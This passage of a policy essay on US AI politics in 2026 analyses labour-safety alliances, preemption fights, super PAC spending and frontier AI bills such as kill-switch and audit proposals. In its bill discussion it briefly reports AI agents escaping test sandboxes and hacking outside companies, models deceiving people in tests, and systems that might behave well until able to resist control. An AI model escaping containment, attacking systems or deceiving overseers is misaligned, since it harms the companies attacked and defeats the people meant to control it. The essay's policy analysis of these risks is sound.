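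The union rejects the broad offer because it would lose state laws on automated management that it fought for. It prefers the narrow offer to the joint bill because the narrow offer protects its members and preempts only other groups' laws. To keep the union in the alliance, the safety group would have to make the joint bill worth almost twice as much to the union (3.5 / 0.3 ≈ 11.7 instead of 6) or raise the bill's chance of passing from 30% to at least 58% (3.5 / 6). Narrow preemption is therefore a greater threat to the alliance than the broad version that the Senate rejected in 2025.

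Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft bill, which targeted state laws on AI development, resembled the narrow version. The AFL-CIO's opposition to it is the best evidence so far that unions will defend state laws that do not mainly concern the workplace. But the federation did not have to turn down a generous offer on jobs to oppose the bill, and it may have feared that Congress would override workplace laws next.

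Safety advocates could also leave the alliance. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report on the same draft *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, which suggests that a bill the AFL-CIO opposed could look like progress to people who care most about frontier models. A safety group might reasonably accept weaker state laws, including some that unions wanted to keep, in exchange for a strict national audit. The alliance would last longer if the partners agreed in advance which state laws neither would trade away.

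### Partisanship, early settlements and distrust

Some safety advocates worry that working with unions will make safety a Democratic cause, and a safety law would still need Republican support. Most large unions support Democrats, fear of job loss has become more partisan, and Sanders called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing" at the assembly.

The alliance also has conservative members. The declaration's signatories include Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, the Institute for Family Studies and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Among union leaders, Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters has grown closer to Trump, though his union did not sign. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House also accused the Future of Life Institute of "doomerism", so avoiding unions would not make it popular with them. The risk of losing Republican support seems to depend more on how the partners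 campaign than on whether unions take part, since a Republican senator can more easily support audits alongside a teachers' union than at a rally against his own president.

A second worry is that unions will settle once they have what their members need. Six days before the assembly, Weingarten and Microsoft announced a standard for AI in schools. The World Socialist Web Site says it restricts the use of teachers' and pupils' data but exempts general products such as Copilot. The site also says the standard expires after two years and that members did not vote on it. Weingarten describes the union's standard as binding and independently certified. Either way, it deals with schools and would not make a frontier model safer.

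A union can settle one dispute and stay interested in another. The artists who wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 thanked him for signing the replica bills and still asked him to sign the safety bill. Weingarten called for a pause less than three months after the agreement with Microsoft. These examples show that leaders may keep speaking out after a settlement, but not that a union would keep spending money or risk a strike. No union has yet had to turn down a large gain for its members to protect a safety law.

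Money is a further source of distrust. Many safety groups depend on donors who became rich from technology, including some who invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round. A union official could suspect such donors of wanting rules that suit their investments, or of focusing on extinction because they don't have to worry about paying rent. Donors may in turn see unions as opponents of useful technology, or ask why some unions take money from the companies they criticise. Allies can also quickly become opponents. Musk supported SB 1047 alongside unions in 2024, and in April 2026 Sanders named him first among the billionaires who want to replace human workers.

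The partners can work around some of this distrust by publishing who funds them and by asking for laws that work regardless of anyone's motives. A publicly funded auditor with legal powers can test Anthropic's models as strictly as OpenAI's, whoever paid for the campaign that created the position. Disagreements over priorities are harder to resolve. A safety group that never helps a union on layoffs can hardly expect the union to use its influence in Congress for a law on self-improving AI, even if the union's president thinks the law is necessary.

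## How job fears can feed national rivalry and a faster race

Weingarten used workers' insecurity as one argument for a pause, but anger over jobs could also speed up frontier AI development. Politicians can answer anxious voters by promising growth and victory over China, or by trying to keep AI infrastructure inside the country. Governments that want to share AI's profits with the public may come to depend on those profits. AI companies facing a voter backlash can spend money to elect friendlier legislators. All of this has begun in the United States, although fear for jobs was seldom the main cause.

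### Growth and victory over China

The White House argues that restraining AI would make Americans less prosperous and less secure. Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes the country's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On 20 November he told reporters that the US was ahead of China but could fall behind if the backlash held up data centres, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

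Some of the economic case is sound. Economists at the bank UBS expect the largest technology firms to spend up to $1.8 trillion on AI in 2027, mostly on data centres. The building boom has raised pay for electricians and other skilled construction workers. But most of the equipment inside a data centre is imported, so much of the gain goes to foreign suppliers.

Democrats use the China argument too. When an interviewer asked Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania about the unpopularity of data centres in December 2025, he replied that the real question was whether AI would be developed in the United States or "in communist China" (Semafor, *China’s AI threat becomes bipartisan issue*, 2025).

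This answer does little for someone who expects to lose her job. An accountant whose firm replaces her with software is out of work whether the software comes from California or Hangzhou. She is better off with Californian software only if the government taxes the developer's profits and spends some of the money on people like her. The answer is more relevant to people who worry about national decline, and the trade studies suggest that many voters in places with heavy job losses have that worry.

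The security argument depends on how far ahead the US is. If American laboratories lead by nine months and pause development for six, while Chinese laboratories continue at the same pace, the US still leads by three months. A longer lead would leave more room to regulate, which is McGuire's reason for keeping American chips out of China.

The administration has not consistently protected that lead. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments. Licensing such sales still weakens the administration's argument that slowing down is too risky.

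Trump and Shapiro were both defending data centres, and Trump had made the China argument for years before the 2026 backlash. There is good evidence that politicians cite the race to answer public opposition, but no good evidence that job fears made them want to race.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with six executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord shows how he prefers to handle AI's dangers. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

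The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies could therefore all claim to comply while testing for different things. The accord allows for its measures to become law later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's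 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord could slow a company down if an auditor found a serious fault and the board insisted on fixing it. It could also make a faster race easier to defend, because the White House can cite it when someone proposes a binding law. But it is poor evidence that job fears lead to racing. Basu describes it as a response to a series of safety failures, and its controls deal with cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, not employment.

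On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a legal definition within 60 days. This could confuse the debate over bills to ban superintelligence, because voters may now hear the same term used for both a hypothetical system beyond human control and the chatbot on a government website.

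### Keeping data centres at home

Economic nationalism has also reached AI data centres. On 20 November, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build them in other countries. He compared such projects to the foreign production of computer chips, which he called very destructive to the US. He also claimed that "China will take all of them", according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*.

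Trump had not told his staff about the plan and gave no tax rate or date. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that the power to tax belongs to Congress and that Trump did not say which authority he would use. If his concern was Chinese access to American chips, the Commerce Department had addressed part of it more directly four days earlier by restricting Chinese developers' ability to rent computing power from data centres abroad.

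The tax might even slow American AI. A company that cannot get a permit in Texas or Georgia can currently look for a site overseas, and the tax would make that more expensive just as more states restrict construction. Foreign governments that lost American data centres might also pay for their own, which would add competitors to the race without speeding up American companies.

A bill the Senate approved on 19 November is more likely to speed up construction. It would shorten federal reviews of power plants and transmission lines and make data centres pay for the energy they use. It appears to be the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes in similar terms. If so, senators from both parties have supported faster construction as a way to promote jobs and lower bills. The House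 must still approve the legislation.

Tariffs and visa restrictions are weaker evidence that job fears speed up AI development. Trump's fee on new H-1B petitions came closest to a measure against AI job losses, but it targeted foreign workers rather than AI. The fee may slow AI laboratories slightly by making it harder for them to recruit researchers. A tariff on imported chips or servers would also make data centres more expensive to build. Economic nationalism can make governments more hostile to each other without speeding up their AI companies.

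### Public stakes in AI companies

Both Trump and Sanders have suggested that the public should own part of AI companies. Trump said in June 2026 that if Americans benefited from AI's success, "they're gonna like it better", according to Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan*. Officials and companies had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. Sanders has proposed a 50% stake, obtained through a one-time tax that companies would pay in shares.

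OpenAI has encouraged the smaller version. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that the company has offered the government 5% of its shares. Altman wants every major American AI developer to put the same percentage into a public fund, like the one Alaska uses to share its oil wealth. Congress would probably have to create the fund.

The payments would be small at first. With S for the public's share of the companies, V for their combined value, r for the fraction of the fund paid out each year and N for the population:

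Annual payment per person = S × V × r / N

OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's valuation briefly reached $2 trillion, so their combined valuation, V, is about $3.4 trillion. The table assumes a population of 340 million and an annual payout of 4%.

| Public share | Value of the fund | Value per person | Annual payment per person |
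|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $34 billion | $100 | $4 |
| 5% | $170 billion | $500 | $20 |
| 50% | $1.7 trillion | $5,000 | $200 |

Including Google and other companies would raise these figures, but a 50% tax would probably lower the share prices that the last row depends on. Even so, nobody could live on such a payment after losing a job, and $20 a year is unlikely to make a worried worker like AI. But the government would have $170 billion at stake whenever it considered a rule that might lower share prices.

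The federal government already owns stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven of Cato, a libertarian think tank, compares this to a referee owning part of a team. Trump has also said it is "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) points out that owning Nvidia shares could complicate the government's decisions on export controls, since the company earns more when it can sell abroad.

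The US government has a similar conflict of interest even without owning shares. Under a licensing rule of January 2026, the Treasury takes a percentage of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China, which Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) estimates at 15% to 20%. This gives the government a reason to help its rival buy chips, which would speed up Chinese laboratories more than American ones.

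### How a stake could give the government control

Whether public ownership speeds up AI depends on the rights attached to the shares. In 2025 the US government took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel but no board seats, according to Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. A passive stake like this mainly gives the government a reason to want higher profits. When a Japanese company bought U.S. Steel, however, the government received a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as closing a plant.

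A golden share in an AI laboratory could let the government block the release of a new model until an independent auditor had approved it. The government could use this power quickly, without proving in court that the company had broken a law. Sanders intends his proposed 50% stake to work in a similar way.

But the president might control that veto, and he could use it to block a pause as easily as a release. A stake would be safer if Congress gave the votes to an independent body with a duty to prevent catastrophe and sent the dividends somewhere else.

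No leading AI laboratory has given the government shares yet, so it is too early to say how a stake would change policy.

### California's dependence on AI wealth

California is a better test because its budget already depends on taxing AI wealth. Income tax receipts have been well above forecasts. But if the boom ends in a bust, the state's reserves and borrowing capacity "will be insufficient", according to the legislature's budget analyst, Gabe Petek, quoted in The Signal. He expects the state would then almost certainly have to make lasting cuts or raise revenue within a couple of years.

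So far this has not stopped Governor Newsom from becoming tougher on AI. He made his November safety proposals while the state was counting on Anthropic's employees to sell shares and pay tax on the gains. But he leaves office in January and will not have to balance the next budget.

A state's dependence on tax revenue from AI may affect which rules it chooses more than whether it regulates. An audit costs a company little compared with its value, so California can require one without losing much revenue. A long pause could wipe out the expected growth that supports the company's share price. The state also has a financial reason to prevent a disaster, because a serious AI accident could ruin the same companies. Governors whose budgets depend on AI wealth might therefore accept testing and reporting but resist a slowdown.

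Progressives in the House of Representatives worry about a related kind of dependence. On 29 October they introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses. A government that had promised to rescue the companies would share their losses, so it might hesitate to restrict them.

### Super PACs for and against regulation

The AI industry has also tried to influence who writes the rules, mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates). It started in August 2025 and wants one national framework instead of state laws. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and opposes federal preemption of state laws. The table draws on HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarises an analysis of election filings that the Intercept published on 29 October.

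| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife ($25 million together); venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each) | Anthropic ($20 million, to the network's nonprofit); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spent on the Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $13 million for him |
| Spent on the general election by late October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

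Anthropic gave its money on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Both networks receive money from people with a commercial interest in the rules, so this was partly a contest between rival companies.

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, was Leading the Future's first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, by 39.1% to 35% with most votes counted. Birnbaum and Allison, reporting for Bloomberg, put the spending in support of Bores higher, at over $15 million.

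The attacks may have helped Bores. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the pro-regulation group Encode AI as saying that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But Bores also had millions of dollars of support, and Lasher had the backing of the governor, the retiring congressman and Michael Bloomberg, who gave $10 million towards his candidacy. It is therefore impossible to tell from the result whether Leading the Future's money lost Bores votes or won him some.

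Both networks spent far less after the primaries, with only 5% of their direct spending, or roughly $3 million, going to competitive general-election races. Matt Sledge, who wrote the Intercept's analysis, says the industry cut back once it saw how voters felt about data centres and AI. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thinks the companies underestimated how much people dislike data centres.

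Public hostility probably explains part of the fall, but Public First also spent little, even though its position was popular. Primaries may offer better value, since a few million dollars can decide one in a safe seat, and the winner is almost certain to enter Congress. Leading the Future still had $34 million in October, which it could use to reward or threaten members of Congress while they write AI laws.

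The money has had mixed effects on legislators. Robert Peters, an Illinois state senator who ran for Congress against a candidate Leading the Future supported with $1.4 million, told Bloomberg that such spending has a "chilling effect" on state politicians. Yet in May he and 51 other Illinois senators voted for a bill that would require independent audits of AI developers.

Job fears played only a small part in starting this contest. The industry founded Leading the Future more than a year before the midterms to stop state regulation. But the other side did campaign on job fears. A super PAC funded by the billionaire Chris Larsen ran advertisements for Bores that blamed AI for the loss of "millions of jobs" and for noisy data centres.

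### Preemption at the end of 2026

The companies' main goal, a federal preemption law, looked further away in December 2026 than a year earlier. The Senate had rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, so Trump turned to executive action. He created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

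They may still have had some effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. But the original act mainly concerned automated decisions in areas such as hiring, so replacing it did little to speed up frontier development. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law the same year despite industry requests for a veto.

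The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In its original form, it would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

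Trahan's rewrite would make the federal rules a minimum. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, a state could still require a report within 48 hours, but the federal deadline would override a state's 30-day one. Rules that differ in kind are harder to compare. If a state required an audit every year and federal law required one only before each release, somebody would have to decide which rule protects people more.

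Industry groups prefer a single rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion (94%) would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and the revenue would be smaller if displaced workers paid less tax. The association is also asking Congress to welcome the rapid adoption that many workers fear.

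At a conference on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, suggested that states keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposed blocking state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

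Job fears have strengthened opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws. A former congressman running again in southern Virginia wrote in The New Republic that teachers there were preparing for "Nafta on steroids". He cited the region's loss of a textile mill that once employed 14,000 people, and urged Congress to let Virginia write its own AI rules.

### Calls for a slower pace

Some people in the race say they want to slow it down. The heads of several leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the federal government to help slow the race. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

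Their companies are still competing. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, and it launched a range of more autonomous products on the day of the White House accord. Brockman signed that accord for OpenAI after paying for a campaign against the legislator who wrote a state safety law. These leaders may sincerely want everyone to slow down together, but each has a reason to keep going until the others are required to stop. A law could solve that problem within the United States.

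Such a law would still not cover China. Axios reported that on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue between the two governments, with another exchange due by November. The agreement weakens the claim that China will not discuss the dangers of AI, but it does not limit what either country's laboratories may train. Four days later, Trump again promised not to "stifle" the technology. The talks could stop an accident from becoming an international crisis without slowing the race.

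## Whether rules born of job fears would make advanced AI safer

Workers who fear for their jobs have won contract terms on AI and laws against automated dismissal, but these rules do not apply to a laboratory training its next model. To make a catastrophe less likely, a rule has to apply to a dangerous model early, possibly before anyone outside the laboratory has used it. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed some measures to address job losses and others to address dangerous models.

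| Policy | What it regulates | Effect on catastrophic risk | How companies could avoid it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Warner and Hawley) | Large companies' reporting of AI layoffs | No direct effect | Give another reason for a layoff | Not passed |
| Taxes on automation | Employers that replace workers, or AI companies' income | Slightly less money to train new models | Dispute what counts as automation | Several senators' plans |
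| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Audits, incident reports and orders to stop work | Train below the threshold, or claim that benefits outweigh risks | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a large model | Shutdown after a serious incident | Keep the model inside the company | Not passed |
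| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | All developers of advanced AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI | Move abroad, or dispute the definition | Not passed |

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Measures aimed at job losses

The Warner–Hawley bill would require reports of AI layoffs, but companies would still decide which layoffs to attribute to AI, which is also the main weakness of the Challenger tally. Even accurate layoff figures would not show whether a model can help design a virus.

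Hawley has a separate bill on the safety of advanced AI, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he sponsors with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them.

A tax on automation could slow frontier development by reducing what laboratories earn:

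Fall in revenue = share of revenue from taxed uses × fall in those uses

Suppose a laboratory gets 30% of its revenue from software that replaces workers, and a tax reduces sales of that software by 20%. Its revenue falls by 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. If its revenue was doubling every year, it would make up the loss in about a month. A much higher tax would cause a longer delay, but it would also give employers more reason to argue that their software only assists staff. A new company that never hired anyone would owe no tax, because it would have replaced no workers.

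### The FRONTIER Act

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the safety bills. All developers above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Those that earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it.

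An auditor could find that a company follows its plan even if the plan is bad. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would therefore also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and examine models that the company uses only internally.

The bill sets a loose standard, under which a company's precautions are acceptable if its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. A company that expected its model to be worth $1 trillion to the economy and put the chance of a $50 trillion disaster at 1% could claim to pass, because the expected loss would be only $500 billion. The bill does not count lost jobs against the benefits, and a company might even try to count the wages its customers save as a benefit.

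The computing threshold is another weakness, because officials could raise it but not lower it. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations today would fall to the threshold within a year and below it soon after.

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days. The Secretary could then issue a 90-day final order and renew it as long as new findings justified doing so. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day.

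This could stop a dangerous project if the government found out in time. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But officials would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and companies would then have a year from the first licence to hire one, so regular verification might not start for at least a year and a half after the bill became law.

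The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and was in a House committee as of September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to be able to shut down their large models and cut off users. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident, such as a model causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage, or resisting an instruction to shut down. Ignoring the order could cost a company $20 million a day.

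The bill covers only models that a company makes available to others and that earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. A company could keep a more dangerous model for its own research, and the bill would not cover it. A shutdown order would also do little to stop a model that its developer had already released for download, because other people could keep running their copies.

The Kill Switch bill might not have covered the incident that brought it attention. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, but the bill would still not cover any model that OpenAI had not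 yet released, because such a model would not meet its conditions on outside use and revenue.

The FRONTIER Act would apply more clearly, because it treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. A developer would have to report such an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. That deadline would not have helped much in July, since OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

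### The superintelligence ban

The Sanders–Casar bill would go much further, and its effect depends heavily on definitions. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary dated 3 September, applies the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A press release from the bill's introduction on 23 September, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, applies it to systems that exceed human performance "across most domains". Someone could argue that the earlier wording covers models already on sale. The later wording is narrower, but companies could still argue for years about what counts as "most domains". Both versions also ban systems capable of disempowering humanity.

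Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Researchers have caught current models deceiving people in tests, so a strict regulator might apply this ban to existing products.

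Other advanced AI development would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts could dissolve their companies. But a president who disliked the law could undermine it through his choice of officials. If he approved weak rules quickly, the pause would end without much gain in safety. If he left the department unstaffed, the pause could continue indefinitely and Congress would come under pressure to repeal it.

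A company could also move its research abroad. The bill addresses this only by directing the government to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Trump can still veto the bill despite the Democratic victory in November. Even Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the sponsors, told Roll Call that it wanted "a more measured approach".

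### Whether job fears contributed to the safety bills

Sanders made job losses central to his earlier proposals. In March 2026 he and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre moratorium bill. Its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes Elon Musk's prediction that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and Dario Amodei's warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. It includes both in a wider warning about catastrophe. According to Gizmodo, the moratorium would end only after Congress required government approval of AI systems before release and adopted policies to prevent job displacement, among other conditions.

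When Sen. Bernie Sanders announced his plan for public stakes in AI companies in June, he said that AI and robotics threaten "the jobs, privacy rights and mental health" of every American (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). By September his argument had changed. The two press releases for the superintelligence ban describe AI agents that hacked other companies, AI-designed viruses and the possible end of human control, but neither mentions jobs.

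The FRONTIER Act changed in a similar way. Its sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, included provisions on AI education and the workforce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A post on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that the July version dropped the workforce sections, and guesses that the sponsors had included them to attract support. If so, the sponsors used help for workers as a bargaining tool and later decided they didn't need it. In his office's press release for the July bill, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte says that Congress must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

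Lieu and Moran's reasons also concerned safety. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) emphasises catastrophic harm and autonomous systems. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026) notes that the bill came days after OpenAI's disclosure.

The Hugging Face breach cannot explain everything in these bills, because the text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, before the public knew about the attack, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft. The breach probably did more to win attention and allies than to supply ideas. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills because agents had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

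Press releases contain the arguments that politicians expect to work, so they are an imperfect guide to motives. Sanders had been attacking AI companies over jobs for nearly a year, which may be why he was ready with a ban when the incidents occurred. Fear for jobs may also have made voters more willing to listen. But he stopped mentioning jobs when he proposed his strictest rules, which suggests that the incidents were the main cause of the September bill and that job fears were at most a secondary one.

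### The proposal to use unrest to win a ban

The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred argue that unrest over automation could lead to an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research. Their University of Oslo paper, *Automation and Its Discontents*, appeared in the journal *Philosophy of AI*.

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggested using AI accidents to win such a ban. In their response, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this would work. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, and a very large one may come too late. A dangerous AI system could also give no warning, behaving well until it was powerful enough to resist control. And it is hard to justify allowing serious accidents for the sake of a ban that may never follow. Sterri and Skjelbred think widespread job losses are more likely than AI accidents and harder to explain away.

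Their plan would work only if five things were true:

1. AI displaces many workers quickly, or makes them expect it.
2. These workers direct their anger at AI.
3. Campaigners can turn the anger into a demand to stop frontier research.
4. Labour movements can cooperate across borders to get a ban that governments enforce.
5. All this happens before AI can threaten humanity's survival.

The speed of job losses matters because gradual losses give workers time to find other jobs and governments time to make small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred add that people who lose work gradually may blame themselves for not learning new skills. So far, the payroll data on young workers appear to show gradual losses. People could still mobilise because they expect to lose their jobs, but Zhang and Menon found that warning Americans that job losses would come sooner barely changed what they wanted from government.

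There is better evidence that worried workers will turn against the technology. In the Spanish survey, they were much more likely than others to want the government to slow it down. But voter turnout was lower in American counties with more robots, and some people who understand automation still prefer restrictions on foreigners.

It is harder to see why the anger would lead to a ban on research. Sterri and Skjelbred expect people to support freezing AI at a level where it can't threaten more jobs, which would also prevent more dangerous systems. But workers could protect their jobs by restricting what employers use, without caring what laboratories study. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that a ban on deployment would leave investors free to fund research and wait for the ban to end. Suddenly releasing the resulting models could then cause more unemployment and danger than gradual adoption.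 Their plan therefore depends on workers demanding more than they need to protect their own jobs.

International cooperation seems the weakest part of the plan. American unions disagree about whether data centre construction should stop even at home. China permits only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls, so Chinese workers could not campaign independently for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that unemployment around the world would give workers a common cause. After the China shock, however, the American legislators whose districts lost the most jobs became more hostile to China. Workers in a country with leading AI companies might also prefer a share of the profits to a ban.

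Even if each of the five conditions had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the plan would have only about a 17% chance of success (0.7^5 = 0.168). The plan could still be worth trying if the alternative were extinction and trying it did no harm, but it could do considerable harm.

### Danger before mass unemployment

Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that a labour backlash would come too late, since companies can build a dangerous model faster than employers can reorganise around it. They reply that frontier models cost so much that investors will want profits along the way, and that companies would therefore have to sell products that automate work before they could afford to build anything that threatens humanity.

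This reply is somewhat persuasive, because laboratories depend on revenue and investment. But investors have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars while measured job losses remain small. AI agents also broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026. Those incidents were far from an existential catastrophe, but they show that some dangers can arrive well before mass unemployment.

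They also weaken the argument that accidents may give no warning. Within months of the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress introduced a ban, the heads of leading laboratories called for a slower pace, and a major union's president demanded a pause. Unemployment has not had a comparable effect. But Congress has not passed any of the bills, and Meta attributed its own model's attack on another company to a testing misconfiguration, the sort of explanation Sterri and Skjelbred expected companies to give.

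### Models inside laboratories

Laws designed to protect jobs may also miss the most dangerous uses of AI. A bank that replaces 5,000 call-centre workers would stand out in a count of layoffs, while a laboratory that uses AI to do the work of 200 researchers would hardly appear. The laboratory might report nothing if it hired fewer people instead of laying anyone off, even though its AI could be helping to design a successor that nobody can control.

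Supporters of a labour coalition can reply that its members could write a broader law, like the FRONTIER Act, whose verification rules and emergency orders cover internal use. But safety advocates would have to insist on covering internal use, and unions would have to refuse any bargain that dropped it.

### Compensation and the ethics of withholding it

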